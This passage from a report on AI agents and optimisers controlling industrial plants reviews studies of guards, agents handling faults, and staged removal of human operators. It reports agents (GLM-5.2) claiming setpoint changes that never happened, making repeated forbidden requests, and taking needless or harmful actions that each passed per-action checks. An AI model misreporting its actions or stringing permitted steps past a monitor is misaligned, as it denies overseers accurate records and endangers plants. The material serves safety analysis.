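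Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits that the operators had set. The local control system at each data centre then checked them again against its own limits, which gave some protection against a fault in the cloud software. The system monitored continuously for broken limits and, if it found one, switched automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. The cloud and the site stayed in constant communication, the old rules were kept as a backup, and operators could override the system at any time.

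The developers kept the software within a narrower range than it could have used and accepted smaller savings. Over nine months, the improvement on past performance rose from 12 to about 30 per cent. Comparing this with the earlier 40 per cent doesn't show how much of the savings was lost to the narrower range, because the 40 per cent came from a test at one site and the 30 per cent is an average over several. Gamble and Gao also don't report how often the safeguards stepped in, which would be the best evidence of how much the system relied on them.

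The trials with Trane followed, at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the software and Trane's fixed rules controlled the system on alternate days. The software used 9 per cent less energy than the rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and kept within the comfort limits about as often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these results as two field experiments, not as evidence of a broad and lasting roll-out.

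*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from learned control in one working data centre, but *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes such control as still at an early stage in production-scale data centres.

Jim Gao, who co-wrote both Google announcements, now runs Phaidra. In March 2026 the company announced software that sends setpoints to the liquid-cooling units of AI data centres (Phaidra, 2026). The software reacts to the computers' power use before the coolant warms up, which cuts the response time from 3 to 5 minutes to under 10 seconds. Phaidra reports that temperature overshoots were 75 to 80 per cent smaller than with well-tuned PID control, and that the cloud company CoreWeave is extending the software across its liquid-cooled data centres. No operator could approve setpoints at that speed, so guards matter more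 than they did in 2018, but the announcement doesn't describe any.

### Five ways to check an agent's actions

None of these deployments compared one guard with another. *OperAItor*, which Vyas and Mercangöz of Imperial College London published in November 2026, makes that comparison in a simulated chemical plant. In the plant, a reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column purifies the acetone. The plant has eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms and a spare for each of its five main pumps. It also has 11 safety interlocks, six of which stop the plant.

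When something goes wrong, an AI agent built on a language model receives the alarms, measurements and a ranked list of likely faults. It proposes up to three commands, such as starting a spare pump, changing a setpoint or reducing the feed, but it can't bypass the interlocks. Each of the 20 scenarios contains one to three faults, and 18 of the scenarios end in a plant stop if no agent intervenes.

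All commands had to be valid and within their permitted ranges. Beyond that, the researchers compared five arrangements. One applied no further check. In another, a second call to the same language model judged the proposal. A third simulated the next 30 minutes. The fourth used fixed rules to check that the agent had cited real evidence, identified the hazard, stayed within its authority and followed procedure, and the fifth added a simulation to those rules. An agent whose proposal failed could try again, up to four proposals in all. These are the numbers of plant stops in the main comparison:

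| Language model | No further check | Language model as judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

With the three more capable models, the checked agents had between 5 and 8 stops instead of 18. But the same agents had 7 stops without any further check, so nearly all the improvement came from having an agent take sensible actions, such as starting a spare pump. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance. The checked agents recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of a $399,000 loss, but $360,000 of that loss is an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so the money figures mostly reflect the number of stops.

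The choice of check mattered much more for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. Fixed rules cut its stops from 13 to 7, while using the model as its own judge raised them to 15. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the unchecked agent did nothing, but the agent with fixed rules started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. The rules required a structured record for each proposal and gave specific reasons for each rejection. This may have steered the weak model towards a usable command, which may have helped more than blocking bad actions did.

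Checks seemed to matter more when the agent acted more often. In a separate set of runs, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes for as long as the fault remained detectable. It had 9 stops without a further check, 11 with the judge, 5 with simulation, 5 with fixed rules, and 6 with both simulation and fixed rules. These runs also differed from the main comparison in their diagnosis and feedback, so the number of decisions may not fully explain the result.

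Two of those runs show harmful actions that a range check can miss. In one, the reflux drum, which holds liquid for return to the column, began to leak. The unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the controls drained it faster, and the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the fault instead of 36. In the other, the hydrogen vent lost capacity. The agent repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure setpoint until the drum ran low, and the plant stopped after the original fault had cleared. AI agents in a study by the chemical company SABIC also caused trips through actions that were each permitted.

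Even the strictest arrangement could miss such a sequence. It measures the plant's safety margin on a scale from 1 in normal operation to 0 at a trip limit. It rejects an action if the simulation crosses a limit or if the action lowers the margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. Six actions in a row that each lower the margin by 0.15 would all pass, because each comparison starts from the plant's state after the previous action. Together they would reduce the margin from 1 to 0.1. A limit on the total margin lost would stop the sequence much sooner.

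The simulation check also had an advantage it would not have in a real plant, because its simulator exactly copied the simulated plant, including the active faults. The experiment therefore did not test how well the check works when the simulator differs from the plant. A simulator of a real plant would have to rely on a diagnosis of the faults, and the diagnostic method in the main comparison ranked a true fault first in only 14 of the 20 scenarios. In the other six, a simulator using the top-ranked fault would have tested the agent's action on the wrong problem.

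The researchers also paused the plant while the agents worked. If the reflux pump fails and nobody acts, the plant stops after about 414 seconds. Mistral 7B with simulation took an average of 405 seconds per decision on their hardware, which would leave almost no time to act. GPT-5 nano with fixed rules took 28 seconds, which would leave ample time.

*OperAItor* doesn't present any of the five arrangements as proof of safety. Its fixed rules come from a framework called ADMIT. *ADMITBench* (2026), a related tool for evaluating AI advice in industry, states that its first release is not a mechanism for approving deployment.

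### The cost of strict guards

A guard can block good actions as well as bad ones, just as an operator can. If 1 per cent of actions are wrong, a guard that stops 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the right ones will block about twice as many right actions as wrong ones. That may be worthwhile in normal operation, where a blocked action often wastes only a little energy, but it may not be during a fault, when blocking the right action can lead to a trip.

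The simulation check in *OperAItor* looked for actions that would restore normal operation within 30 minutes. That standard sounds reasonable, but it was strict. When GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly, its first proposal passed in only 3 per cent of decisions. If no proposal passed, the system could apply the best one that was still better than doing nothing. Without this option, the check would have blocked many partial remedies, such as reducing the feed to gain time.

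After some faults, a guard has no good corrective action to approve. In the four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, none of the single actions that the researchers tested kept the plant within its limits. A guard should allow calls for help and controlled shutdowns, since either may be the best response in such cases.

In the chiller trials, the software had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. Building managers had never written such limits down before, and some of them conflicted. When the conflicts left no permitted action, control went back to the conventional controller, which followed fixed rules. The engineers also found several cases in which the conventional controller had taken an action that the software would have chosen but was not allowed to take, and they relaxed the limits with Trane's help. Other plants could find such limits by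 logging every blocked action, along with what the conventional controller did in the same conditions.

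## AI agents doing the operator's correcting

Besides blocking bad settings, an operator has to notice when the plant is in trouble, find the cause and choose a response. Suppliers are now building AI agents for this work. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* reports that in October 2026 the three companies announced agents that will "recommend or initiate corrective actions", while staff keep control of critical decisions.

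In 2026, researchers tested such agents in a simulated chemical plant, a real air-handling plant and a simulated timber kiln. The agents nearly always succeeded in the chemical plant and always failed in the kiln. This difference probably depended more on what the agents could observe than on how well they reasoned.

### Keeping a simulated plant within its limits

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* describes how Khalid Alhazmi of the chemical company SABIC had reasoning models take the operator's place in running the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant during disturbances. Reasoning models are language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. The plant shuts down automatically if the reactor's pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals, its temperature reaches 175°C, or one of three vessels gets too full or too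 empty.

The software called the agent whenever a new alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. Each time, the agent picked a diagnosis from a list of twelve and chose one action. It could change a setpoint, switch on one of two ready-made protective controls, start a ready-made procedure such as a 25 per cent production cut, do nothing, or shut down the plant. It could not move a valve directly. Before choosing, it could try an action in a simulator of the plant without the disturbance. A separate check then compared the chosen action with fixed limits and, for most kinds of action, simulated the next six hours.

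In five of the 13 scenarios, basic regulatory control alone was enough. In another five, a disturbance always tripped the plant under basic control, and in the last three, the plant had to change to a product grade that basic control couldn't reach. Alhazmi ran each scenario with three patterns of sensor noise, for a total of 39 episodes per arrangement. An orderly shutdown counted as a failure.

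| Arrangement | Episodes within limits (of 39) | Episodes where the agent named the right cause at some point | Proposals that broke fixed limits | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | – | – | – |
| Full conventional control | 39 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 85% | 3 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 82% | 10 | $1.31 |
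| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 77% | 27 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 74% | 13 | $0.07 |

Basic control did badly partly because Alhazmi had switched off two protective controls from the plant's published design. One corrects the mix of reactants, and the other cuts production as the plant nears a limit. The agents could switch both on. With both on, conventional control also kept the plant within its limits in all 39 episodes.

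A fixed table of rules did just as well at staying within limits. Alhazmi based the rules on ordinary alarm practice, such as cutting production when pressure becomes critical, and didn't tune them to the scenarios. Avoiding a trip on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. A fault for which nobody had built a response would be a harder test, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

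Alhazmi also removed the run-time checks from the main arrangement, Sonnet 5 at high effort. It stayed within limits in all 39 episodes without the simulation check, and again in all 39 with no checks. This agrees with *OperAItor*, where most of the benefit came from having an agent act. But the result is weak evidence on whether a plant needs the checks, because they had almost nothing to stop. In the original runs, the simulation blocked nothing and the fixed limits blocked three proposals, all at or barely beyond the limit. Alhazmi did not repeat the test with GLM-5.2, which broke the fixed limits nine times as often. Even the unchecked agent could choose only from the same menu of actions.

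Even with no failures in 39 episodes, the true failure rate in such scenarios could be as high as about 7 per cent. It could be higher still, because three runs of one scenario that differ only in noise are not independent tests.

### Wrong diagnoses and needless actions

The main agent was clearly better than the fixed rules at diagnosis. It named the right cause in all 15 episodes that tripped basic control, while the rule table did so in two. The scoring was generous, since an episode counted as correct if the agent gave the right answer at any point, even if it later changed that answer. The agents' final diagnoses were less accurate. The right diagnosis also made no difference to whether the plant stayed within its limits, although it would still help a repair crew know which part to fix.

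A wrong diagnosis could do real damage. Agents supervised 156 episodes in all, and three ended in a trip:

- Sonnet 5 at low effort faced a disturbance in the mix of reactants while the plant was running at high production. It blamed a sticking valve, switched on the control that cuts production and kept adjusting setpoints. The mix stayed wrong, and the stripper, a vessel that purifies the product, overfilled after 11.6 hours. At high effort, with the same noise, the model found the real cause, corrected the mix and cut production in stages while the correction took effect. This is a single pair of runs, so chance may explain the difference.
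- GLM-5.2 met a random variation in the feed that basic control could handle alone. The reactor's pressure was normal and nothing was near a limit, but the agent diagnosed several faults at once. It switched on both protective controls, cut production and moved setpoints until the stripper ran empty.
- In another scenario GLM-5.2 correctly diagnosed a composition problem and switched on the right control. It then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened, and its new corrections overfilled the stripper.

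Every action that led to these trips had passed the checks. The checks evaluated one action at a time, and their simulation left out the disturbance, so it could predict a safe result for an action that later helped trip the plant.

Needless action was common and usually harmless. In 60 episodes across the four arrangements, the right response was to do nothing. The agents acted in 42 of them, and one of those 42 ended in a trip. An operator's w is the share of right decisions that the operator spoils. The equivalent for an agent is 42 in 60 if any needless action counts, or 1 in 60 if only trips count. Neither figure includes lost production. In the episodes with a dangerous disturbance, the main agent ran a reactant feed about 19 per cent below its level under full conventional control.

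Alhazmi did not compare the agents with human operators, so the results don't show whether a trained crew would have done better or worse. The simulation also assumed that each accepted action took effect three minutes after the agent's decision, regardless of the model's real response time. The agents were responding to disturbances rather than reviewing an optimiser's advice, so it is still unknown how often they would catch wrong recommendations.

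### Reaching a target on real equipment

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave AI agents control of a working plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant uses commercial equipment to supply a test chamber with very dry air, like that in industrial dry rooms. In eight live runs, the agent had to raise the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber into a target band. In six others, it had to raise the chamber's temperature by about 0.6°C. GLM-5.2 controlled most of the runs, and GPT-5.6-sol controlled some of the dew-point runs.

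The agents reached the band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs reached it within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs took about an hour. The other two temperature runs began with the chamber still warm from other people's experiments, and the target may have been out of reach. In one of them, the agent issued no command for three hours. The other ended at 41 minutes, after the agent made five forbidden requests in a row.

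A safety layer, which used the same code in every run, refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. The researchers had allowed the agent to change only one setpoint per run and had not told it which one or what limits applied, so it had to learn these from the refusals. Fifteen of the refused commands were for a different setpoint, nine exceeded a cumulative limit and one was too large a step. In 11 cases the agent tried to change the chilled-water setpoint, which was sensible because the plant's documentation recommends adjusting it together with the supply-air temperature.

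The layer also refused commands if a person had recently changed something on the plant, although nobody did so during the runs. That rule would matter in a control room where an agent and an operator share the work, because each could otherwise undo the other's corrections.

These tasks were easy because each had a clear goal, a slow process and only one setting to adjust. A conventional controller could probably have done them once someone had connected it to the right setpoint. The runs show that an agent can work out which setpoint to use and then hold a target on real equipment, which is considerably easier than handling a fault.

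### Corrections that never happened

In one temperature run, GLM-5.2 issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time it reported five setpoint changes, four of them with a value supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it noted that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant.

In at least four of the 14 runs, Joo and Kim found reports of changes that had not been made. They also had two language models compare the agents' factual claims with the evidence available at the time. The share of claims that lacked support was 24 to 68 per cent in GLM-5.2's runs and 4 to 19 per cent in those of GPT-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data at every turn. GPT-5.6-sol was also one of the two judges, but its scores were very similar, run by run, to those of the other judge, Claude Opus 5.5.

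GLM-5.2 seemed to do better when it was given the current readings at every turn and asked again whenever it answered without consulting the plant. The unsupported share was 31 to 38 per cent in two runs done this way and 47 to 59 per cent in similar runs without these prompts. The comparison is rough because those two runs were also shorter.

A correction that the agent invents may be worse than no correction. If an operator neglects a deviation, a supervisor who asks about it will probably learn that nobody has acted. But if the agent falsely reports that it has changed the setpoint five times, the supervisor may leave the plant alone or conclude that the setpoint has no effect. Meanwhile, the correction probability p is zero. Joo and Kim recommend treating the safety layer's log, not the agent's account, as the record of what happened. Software could also compare the two and raise an alarm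 when the agent reports a change that the log does not contain.

### A drifting sensor that no agent found

The Swedish research institute RISE tested AI agents on an error that human operators also find hard. According to the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, the agents monitored a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill and had to diagnose faults and request actions within set limits. A moisture sensor gradually began to give wrong readings. None of the AI models identified the fault, no alarm went off, and the timber was damaged.

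The magazine doesn't name the models, give the number of runs or describe what data the agents received. The agents may have overlooked good evidence or had none. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, emphasises the second possibility. He thinks an agent's tools determine both how good it is, through what they let it see, and how dangerous it is, through what they let it do.

RISE responds by adding descriptions to industrial data, such as what a sensor measures, where it sits, its unit and which values are plausible. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a kiln but would be a serious fault in a cooling system. These descriptions would help an agent recognise an implausible reading. They would help less with a drifting sensor in a control loop, because the loop keeps the sensor's reading at a plausible target.

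The work is part of a project called OTTO. Vinnova's project record, *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), lists robust AI close to the process among the tasks the agency is funding and gives an end date of April 2029, so a fuller test may follow.

### Why SABIC's agents did better

The disturbances in the SABIC scenarios changed the plant itself. When the mix of reactants went wrong, the pressure rose, an alarm triggered the agent, and several other measurements changed. Alhazmi injected no sensor faults, although "sensor fault" was on the list of possible diagnoses. In the kiln, the sensor was wrong. If the controller held the biased reading at the target, as controllers do, there was no abnormal value to set off an alarm.

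SABIC's agents also received a summary instead of the raw measurements. For each limit, it showed how far away the plant was and how soon it would reach the limit on the current trend. It listed valves that were fully open or closed, forecast what would happen if nobody acted, and compared the plant with a simulation of normal operation. It also reported mass balances that were off, and related instruments that disagreed, by more than twice the usual variation. Some of these comparisons could reveal a bad sensor, but nobody has tested whether the agents would have interpreted them correctly.

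The summary's trends covered the last four hours, which would be a problem in a kiln. A moisture sensor that drifts by 0.1 percentage points a day moves by about 0.017 points in that time, far too little to stand out from noise.

Small changes to a summary can determine whether an agent detects an error. In three of the nine SABIC episodes with a change of product grade, the main agent did nothing, and the product settled 13.6 percentage points away from the grade ordered. These episodes still count among the 39 successes because a wrong grade doesn't break a safety limit. The summary listed both the ordered and measured grades, so the agent could have calculated the difference. When Alhazmi added a line stating the difference, the agent acted in all nine episodes, and the product settled within about 0.4 points of the target.

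### What an agent has to be shown

No amount of reasoning can detect an error that leaves the agent's data unchanged. The kiln from the earlier example shows how much each kind of evidence is worth. Suppose an agent starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that the moisture sensor is wrong. After three weeks of drift, the third load has come out at a true 7.9 per cent moisture, while the sensor reads 10. By Bayes' rule,

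new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the sensor has drifted / chance of it if not)

The sensor reads 10 whether or not it has drifted, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the suspicion of drift stays at 5 per cent. This much drift would make the drying time one standard deviation longer than usual, but thick boards could also explain a delay of that length, so the ratio for it is only about 1.6. An oven test that shows 7.9 per cent, with an uncertainty of 1 point, has a ratio of about 9. Weighing the load gives the same figure with an uncertainty of 1.4 points, so its ratio is about 3.

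| Evidence the agent has seen | Suspicion that the sensor has drifted |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings only | 5% |
| Plus drying time | 8% |
| Plus the oven test | 44% |
| Plus the weights of the load | 71% |

The calculation assumes normally distributed errors, independent evidence and only one alternative explanation, a drift of 2.1 points. A real agent would have to consider others. But an agent that sees only the sensor and the drying time has little reason to act, however capable it is. At 44 per cent, a second oven test would be well worth running, so an agent should be able to order one.

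The agent also needs something to prompt it to check. SABIC's software called its agents after alarms and every two hours. In the kiln, no alarm will sound, and an agent called every two hours would usually find that nothing had happened since its last check. It would be better to call the agent after each load and give it the results of all recent loads to compare.

The agent also needs to know what its data mean. Joo and Kim tested this separately from the live runs, using nine tasks from the Korean plant's records and four models with public weights. Each task contained a tempting wrong answer. In one, a drying unit's own automatic logic had stopped it twice outside its schedule, which looked like a fault. With only numerical addresses and raw values, the agents avoided the tempting answer about 6 per cent of the time. Names and units raised this to about 60 per cent, and a text about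 the plant's sensors, equipment and past incidents raised it to 80 per cent.

Part of the last gain came from the agent looking up the answer in the text. In three of the tasks, the text stated what the agent needed to know, and the rate rose by 45 to 70 percentage points. In two diagnosis tasks where the text lacked the relevant lesson, the rate rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other. Still, a model with 9 billion parameters scored higher with the text than one with about 750 billion did without it.

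An experienced operator would tell a new colleague much of this information. At the Korean plant, one dew-point sensor in the chamber reads high, and the relative-humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5 per cent, where the plant mostly runs. An agent without these notes has no obvious reason to distrust these readings.

Storing the notes where the agent could find them isn't enough. In one incident at the plant, a humidity reading held at 0 per cent had set off a series of shutdowns. The agents earned full marks for identifying the trigger when their instructions included the lesson from that incident, but a third of the marks when the lesson was available only in the plant's searchable journal. Across this and a similar incident, they used the search tool in only 4 of 24 trials. Operators don't always read old logs either, but those who were present for an incident remember it.

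If a company replaces the operator with an agent and also stops the regular rounds of the plant, it loses both the person who made the corrections and a source of the information used to make them. It could keep the rounds or install cameras and extra sensors, but it should count those costs when comparing the agent with the operator.

### The same agent on every unit

A company that builds one good agent will want to run copies of it everywhere, and those copies won't always make the same mistakes. Each of the three SABIC trips happened in only one of its scenario's three runs, and the same model avoided a trip in the other two. But in another scenario, the main agent failed to notice that the product grade was wrong in all three runs, because the summary presented the problem badly every time. Copies may therefore make different choices when a decision is close, but all miss what their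 summaries leave out.

Using different models may not solve the problem. Every model RISE tested missed the drifting sensor. If the models all received the same inadequate data, another model would probably have missed it too.

Copies of one agent, like operators who all took the same course, tend to catch or miss the same errors. Suppose the sensors in 40 kilns all drift in the same way, and each kiln's operator independently has a 10 per cent chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices, and can warn the others, is 98.5 per cent. Now suppose copies of an agent replace the operators, and there is a 10 per cent chance that their shared data and instructions let them recognise the drift. The average number of kilns where the drift is noticed is still four, but the chance that anyone raises the alarm falls to 10 per cent.

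Joo and Kim propose, but have not yet tested, a way to describe many similar plants to agents. A common description would cover what the plants share, and a separate one for each plant would cover its own details and history. Every agent could use a lesson that someone added to the common description, which is an advantage over 40 operators who may never meet. But an incorrect entry there, such as a note that a certain type of sensor doesn't drift, would mislead every agent. The separate descriptions would preserve some of the local knowledge that makes operators' judgements differ, if people at each site kept adding to them.

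A second agent that reads the same summary would provide little independent checking. For the 40 kilns, a technician who oven-tests a few boards from each load and can stop the next load would probably provide more, even if the technician is less consistent than the agent, because the oven test doesn't depend on the sensor.

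## Deciding when an operator can be removed

A company that has added guards, an agent or regular oven tests still has to decide whether its model can run without an operator's approval. Its main evidence is likely to be the model's good record in advisory mode, but that record is partly due to the operators.

### What a good advisory record shows

Suppose one harmful error reaches the plant every 20 days in advisory mode, and operators stop 95 per cent of the model's wrong recommendations. The model must then be making one harmful error a day, of which 19 out of 20 never reach the plant. If the company removes the operators and nothing else stops the errors, all of them will. In general,

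errors without operators = errors with operators / (1 − c)

The same record would mean one error every 10 days without operators if the catch rate c were 50 per cent, and five a day if it were 99 per cent. A plant's record is therefore a weaker guide to the model's error rate when operators catch more of the errors.

This calculation attributes every error to the model, while the joint error formula also includes errors that operators introduce. If operators caused half of the recorded errors, the model alone would make one every two days.

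### Estimating the model's own error rate

The company has to log every recommendation beside the setting the operator applied, so that it can separate the model's errors from the operators'. The log should include recommendations that disappeared before anyone acted on them. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from any user's. Without a separate identity, an engineer who finds a setpoint of 10.2 in the plant's history can't tell whether a person or the software chose it.

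Operators should also record why they overrode a recommendation, perhaps by picking from a short list: a suspect sensor, maintenance nearby, a shortage of steam, too large a step, or bad experience at that setting. If they rejected 40 recommendations because technicians had warned them about the purity analyser, the company knows it needs another way to get those warnings to the system before removing the operators.

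Engineers then judge which overrides were needed, using laboratory results and maintenance records that arrived later. They should do this without knowing which setting came from the model. They also need to check a random sample of accepted recommendations, because operators don't override errors they miss.

Suppose the log contains 10,000 recommendations and operators overrode 400 of them. The reviewers conclude that 90 of those overrides were needed. They also check a tenth of the 9,600 accepted recommendations and find one error, so they estimate that about 10 of the 9,600 were wrong. The model's error rate e is then about 1 per cent and the catch rate about 90 per cent. Operators also overrode 310 of the 9,900 correct recommendations, so w, the share they spoiled, is at most about 3 per cent.

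One error in a sample of 960 is too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. The accepted recommendations could plausibly contain between zero and about 56 errors, so the catch rate could be as low as 62 per cent or close to 100. The estimate of e, which matters most once the operators have gone, is much more precise, at 0.9 to 1.5 per cent, because the reviewers examined every override.

Some overrides will remain hard to judge. The operator was right to refuse if a technician confirms that the analyser was faulty, but when the reason given is that the column "behaves badly" at that steam rate, nobody may ever know whether the override was needed. The company can calculate e twice, counting all the doubtful overrides as needed and then none of them, to see whether the decision changes.

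### Running the model silently

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the model receives live data and logs its recommendations, but nobody in the control room sees them, so automation bias can't lead operators to follow them. Reviewers can concentrate on the largest disagreements between the operators and the model. Agreement doesn't prove that a setting was right, since both may have relied on the same biased sensor.

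Silent running can't show how the plant would have responded to actions that nobody took. Suppose the distillation column has passed the point where more steam makes separation worse, but the model recommends 2 per cent more steam every hour. If the operators keep the steam at 10 tonnes an hour, the log after ten hours contains ten minor-looking disagreements of 2 per cent each. In closed-loop mode, the model would have increased the steam by 22 per cent over the same period.

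During silent running, the plant follows the operators' choices, so the model's errors can't build up from one decision to the next. Silent running therefore doesn't measure the growth factor a, and a model with a dangerous value of a can pass a year-long test.

Older records may fill part of the gap. If operators have sometimes run the column at 10.2 tonnes with similar feed, engineers can look up what happened. For settings that no operator has tried, engineers need a simulator, which may share the model's mistakes, or a cautious trial on the plant. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate recommend testing first on equipment built for that purpose, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in production.

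### How many decisions are enough

Suppose the model makes a serious error in a share q of its decisions, and the decisions are independent. The chance of n decisions in a row without a serious error is (1 − q)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 per cent, an error-free run rules out q with 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for q gives approximately

q = 3/n

To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions, the company needs about 30,000 decisions without one. If one occurs, it needs about 47,000 decisions in total, and if two occur, about 63,000.

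| Time between decisions | Time needed for 30,000 decisions | Average time between serious errors at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| 10 minutes | 7 months | 10 weeks |
| 1 hour | 3.4 years | 14 months |
| 1 day | 82 years | 27 years |

In every row, the test lasts three times as long as the average time between errors it is meant to prove. To show that serious errors happen less than once in ten years, a company would need 30 error-free years on one unit, however often the model acts. A controller that acts every minute reaches 30,000 decisions quickly, but if the plant takes hours to respond, most of those decisions repeat the previous one and add little evidence.

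Fifty units could supply 30 years of operation in about seven months, but only if their errors were independent. By a common approximation, N units whose errors have correlation r provide as much evidence as

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent units. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 units count as about 8.5, and the test takes three and a half years. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as two. If they share a model and all run under the same conditions, they may count as little more than one.

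Errors under rare conditions should be counted separately. If an unusual feedstock makes up 2 per cent of the 30,000 decisions, the company has seen only 600 decisions with it, which puts the error rate for that feedstock below 1 in 200. Retraining also weakens the evidence, because the earlier decisions came from a different model. At Liveline's pace of about ten new policies a year for each product, a policy that acted every ten minutes would make some 5,000 decisions before it was replaced. Even if all of them were correct, that would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 1,750.

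Testing the model and its guard separately can shorten the work considerably. Suppose the model makes a serious error less than once in 500 decisions and the guard misses fewer than 5 per cent of such errors. If the two fail independently, a serious error reaches the plant less than once in 10,000 decisions. Demonstrating the model's error rate takes 1,500 error-free decisions. Demonstrating the guard's miss rate takes a test in which it blocks all of 60 deliberately wrong actions. Each result has 95 per cent confidence, so the combination has at least 90 per cent. This shortcut fails if the guard is built on the same assumptions as the model, or if the 60 test actions don't resemble the model's actual errors.

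### Handing over control in stages

A company can require human approval for some decisions and not others. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* recommends extending a system's authority one class of decision at a time, since reliability at one task is no evidence of reliability at another. Timo Lindfors, who heads the network business of the IT company Advania, similarly told the Finnish trade publication ETN that he would start AI management of industrial computer networks with tasks where any harm can be contained. He would require a plan for undoing each change and loosen the limits as the AI succeeds. He knew of no Finnish site where AI changes such a network without a person's approval.

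For a process plant, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Evidence needed before moving on |
|---|---|
| Silent running | No serious error left unexplained, across all the usual feeds and seasons |
| Advice to operators | An estimate of e from reviewed overrides and sampled acceptances, and a named replacement for each reason operators had to intervene |
| Automatic action within narrow limits on one unit | A plant response that matches the forecasts, deviations that shrink after each action, and successful tests of the guards and the fallback |
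| Wider limits on the same unit | Enough decisions near the new limits, including during disturbances |
| More units, added a few at a time | No shared failures, and enough staff to cope if every unit returns to manual at once |

The move from advice to automatic action is the largest step, and Evonik is preparing for it by developing a way to transfer its models' results automatically. Narrow limits make the risk acceptable because they cap the harm from each error while staff see for the first time how the plant responds to the model's own sequence of actions. If the model can set the steam only between 9.8 and 10.2 tonnes an hour, ten increases in a row end at 10.2 instead of 12.2.

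Good results within those limits are weak evidence about wider ones. A column may settle after every change between 9.8 and 10.2 and still flood at 11. The company should therefore widen the range in small steps and check whether deviations are taking longer to settle.

The company should decide in advance what will send the system back a stage, because a manager who has to decide during a profitable month may be tempted to wait. Obvious triggers are a serious error, a laboratory result that contradicts a sensor, a new feedstock, or a model update that has not gone through silent running. Manufacturing Today argues that such changes should reduce a system's authority automatically.

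A trigger can also be too sensitive. Suppose a guard normally blocks an average of one action a week, at random times. A rule that returns the unit to advisory mode after three blocks in a week would do so about four times a year by chance. A limit of five would cause a false return about once every five years, but it would delay the response to a real problem.

A plant can return to manual operation only if somebody can still run the unit by hand. Bainbridge suggests regular manual practice. Suppose a plant has 90 shifts a month, and each of its five crews runs the unit by hand for one shift a month, using 6 per cent more steam during that shift. The practice adds only about 0.3 per cent to the month's steam use. It also gives the company new records of settings that the model didn't choose, which make retraining more reliable.

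### When keeping the operator costs more

Keeping an operator who isn't needed is also an error, though it rarely appears in incident reports. Manufacturing Today describes a factory where an AI system produces a long queue of recommendations overnight, none of which can take effect without a signature. Employees who have approved hundreds of accurate recommendations may stop examining them, in which case requiring a signature delays the work and adds little checking.

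Across the 10,000 logged recommendations, operators made 90 needed overrides and 310 unneeded ones. They were worth keeping only if the average error they caught would have cost more than about 3.4 times as much as the average unneeded override. That is likely for a column that might flood, but much less likely for a cooling fan that might run slightly too fast.

Keeping an operator in place while gathering more evidence also costs money. Suppose a unit makes a decision every ten minutes, and the operator's delays and unneeded overrides cost $500 a day. A test of 30,000 decisions would take 208 days and cost about $104,000. If narrow limits on the unit's actions cap the cost of any error at $1,000, the company would break even at one error every two days, or about 1 in 290 decisions. The company could show that the error rate is below this level with fewer than 900 error-free decisions, which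 would take about six days.

Six days would cover few kinds of weather or feed, so a sensible company would run the test for longer. But a standard of 1 in 10,000 would be stricter than this unit needs, and far too lenient for one where a single error could kill someone. The required error rate should depend on the harm an error could still cause with the guards in place.

Companies can also keep operators for some decisions and remove them from others. The merchants at the spare-parts chain produced nearly all their benefit on a fifth of the products. A plant's override log may show that its operators' benefit is similarly concentrated, for example in start-ups and unusual feeds, and operators could keep approving decisions in those cases.

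### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context.

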